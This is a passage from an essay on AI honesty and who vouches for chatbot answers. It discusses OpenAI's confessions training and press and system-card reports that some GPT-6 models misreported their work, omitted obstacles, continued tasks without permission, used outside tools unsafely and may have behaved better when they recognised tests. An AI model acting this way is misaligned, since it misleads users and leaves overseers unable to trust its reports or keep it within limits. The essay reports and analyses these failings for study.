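OpenAI has also tried to get its models to report when they break the rules. In "Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions", published in December 2025, it trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second message, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, whether it followed them, and any doubts or shortcuts.

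Training rewards a model's answer for many things, such as being correct, helpful and polite, and a model can sometimes earn that reward by hiding a fault. The researchers therefore rewarded the confession only for honesty, which another model judged. The confession did not affect the reward for the answer, even if the model admitted that it had cheated. The researchers expected the model to confess as long as confessing earned the reward more easily than making up a cover story. Grice similarly explained people's habit of honesty by saying that telling the truth is easier than inventing lies.

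The researchers tested the model on tasks designed to tempt it into breaking instructions, exploiting flaws in the grading or inventing facts. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, not just those with violations, so it does not follow that the model confessed to 95.6 per cent of its violations. If a model breaks its instructions in 20 of 100 tests and confesses in 15 of them, it fails to confess in 5 per cent of all tests but in a quarter of those with violations. The paper claims only that the model often confessed honestly and that training improved this somewhat.

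Confessions won't catch every false answer. If a model gives 23:10 as the departure time through an honest mistake, its confession won't reveal the error. Confessions work best when the model has some information about its own fault, such as having guessed the time when it was supposed to look it up, which a traveller would find useful to know. But ordinary users don't normally see a confession with each reply, and if they did, they would have to decide whether to believe the confession too.

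### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model misreported its own work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work.

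Dishonesty was only one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled the launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Jain said that it was hard to keep a model within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name them.

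A false report of this kind can be worse for users than a false train time, because it can be harder to check. Someone who asks an AI agent to book a ticket can look up the departure time elsewhere, but he may have only the agent's report as evidence that it booked the ticket, tried no other website and spent no more than he allowed. The press accounts don't establish whether GPT-6.1 Astra misreported actions that it had correctly represented internally, or had lost track of them. The word "deceptive" suggests the first, but its reports would be unreliable in either case.

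OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, about seven weeks later. Its safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Suppose an agent can't open the railway's booking page, buys a more expensive ticket from a reseller, and reports only that it has booked the train. The report may be true, but it doesn't explain why the traveller paid more.

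OpenAI evidently did not require the new models to be at least as honest as GPT-6 Astra in every respect. It weighed this fault against their other results and published it, which is more useful to readers than withholding it. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi trusts the other results less because of this, since a model may behave better when it can tell it is being checked. If so, a good honesty score in tests would be weaker evidence about what the model tells customers.

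### Vouching for an answer or for a system

Suppose a railway's chatbot answers a million questions a year and gets 1 per cent of them, or 10,000, wrong. (All the numbers here are invented.) Most of the false answers do no harm, and most people who suffer a loss don't claim, so the railway pays $800 each to 50 people, or $40,000 in total. Halving the number of errors would cost $100,000 a year and save about $20,000 in claims, so a railway that considered only claims would not do it.

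A clerk who is unsure about the 23:40, and doesn't want this traveller to come back and blame him, can look at the departure board before he answers. The railway can't worry about each traveller who asks its chatbot, because it doesn't know the conversation is taking place. It can only decide how much to spend on improving the chatbot in general. Bad publicity may change that decision. Air Canada's dispute was over a few hundred dollars, and the embarrassment probably hurt the company far more than the money did. But this is also a reason to improve the system, and perhaps to fix the particular error that made the news.

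A company can be held liable afterwards for a single statement, as the airline was for one chatbot reply to Moffatt. But the airline had to pay because it hadn't taken reasonable care. If it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and the same error had still occurred, Moffatt might have lost. The law required the airline to take reasonable care in advance with the system as a whole.

Developers' promises are also general. When Anthropic writes that Claude should assert only what it believes, it commits itself to training Claude to do so, and perhaps to correcting failures it finds. Safety tests likewise estimate how often a model will deceive users in situations like those in the test. Such an estimate can give a reader good reason to rely on a model, much as a record of accurate timetables does. But it is not the kind of personal commitment Kauffeld or Moran had in mind.

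People can still vouch for single statements. A lawyer does this when she reads every case cited in a brief before signing it, and a company can do something similar in advance. If a railway promised to pay for a taxi whenever its chatbot gave someone the wrong time for the last train, it would be vouching for every such answer, even those no employee had read. The promise would give the railway a reason to connect the chatbot to its live timetable, and it would get the traveller home if the answer was still wrong.
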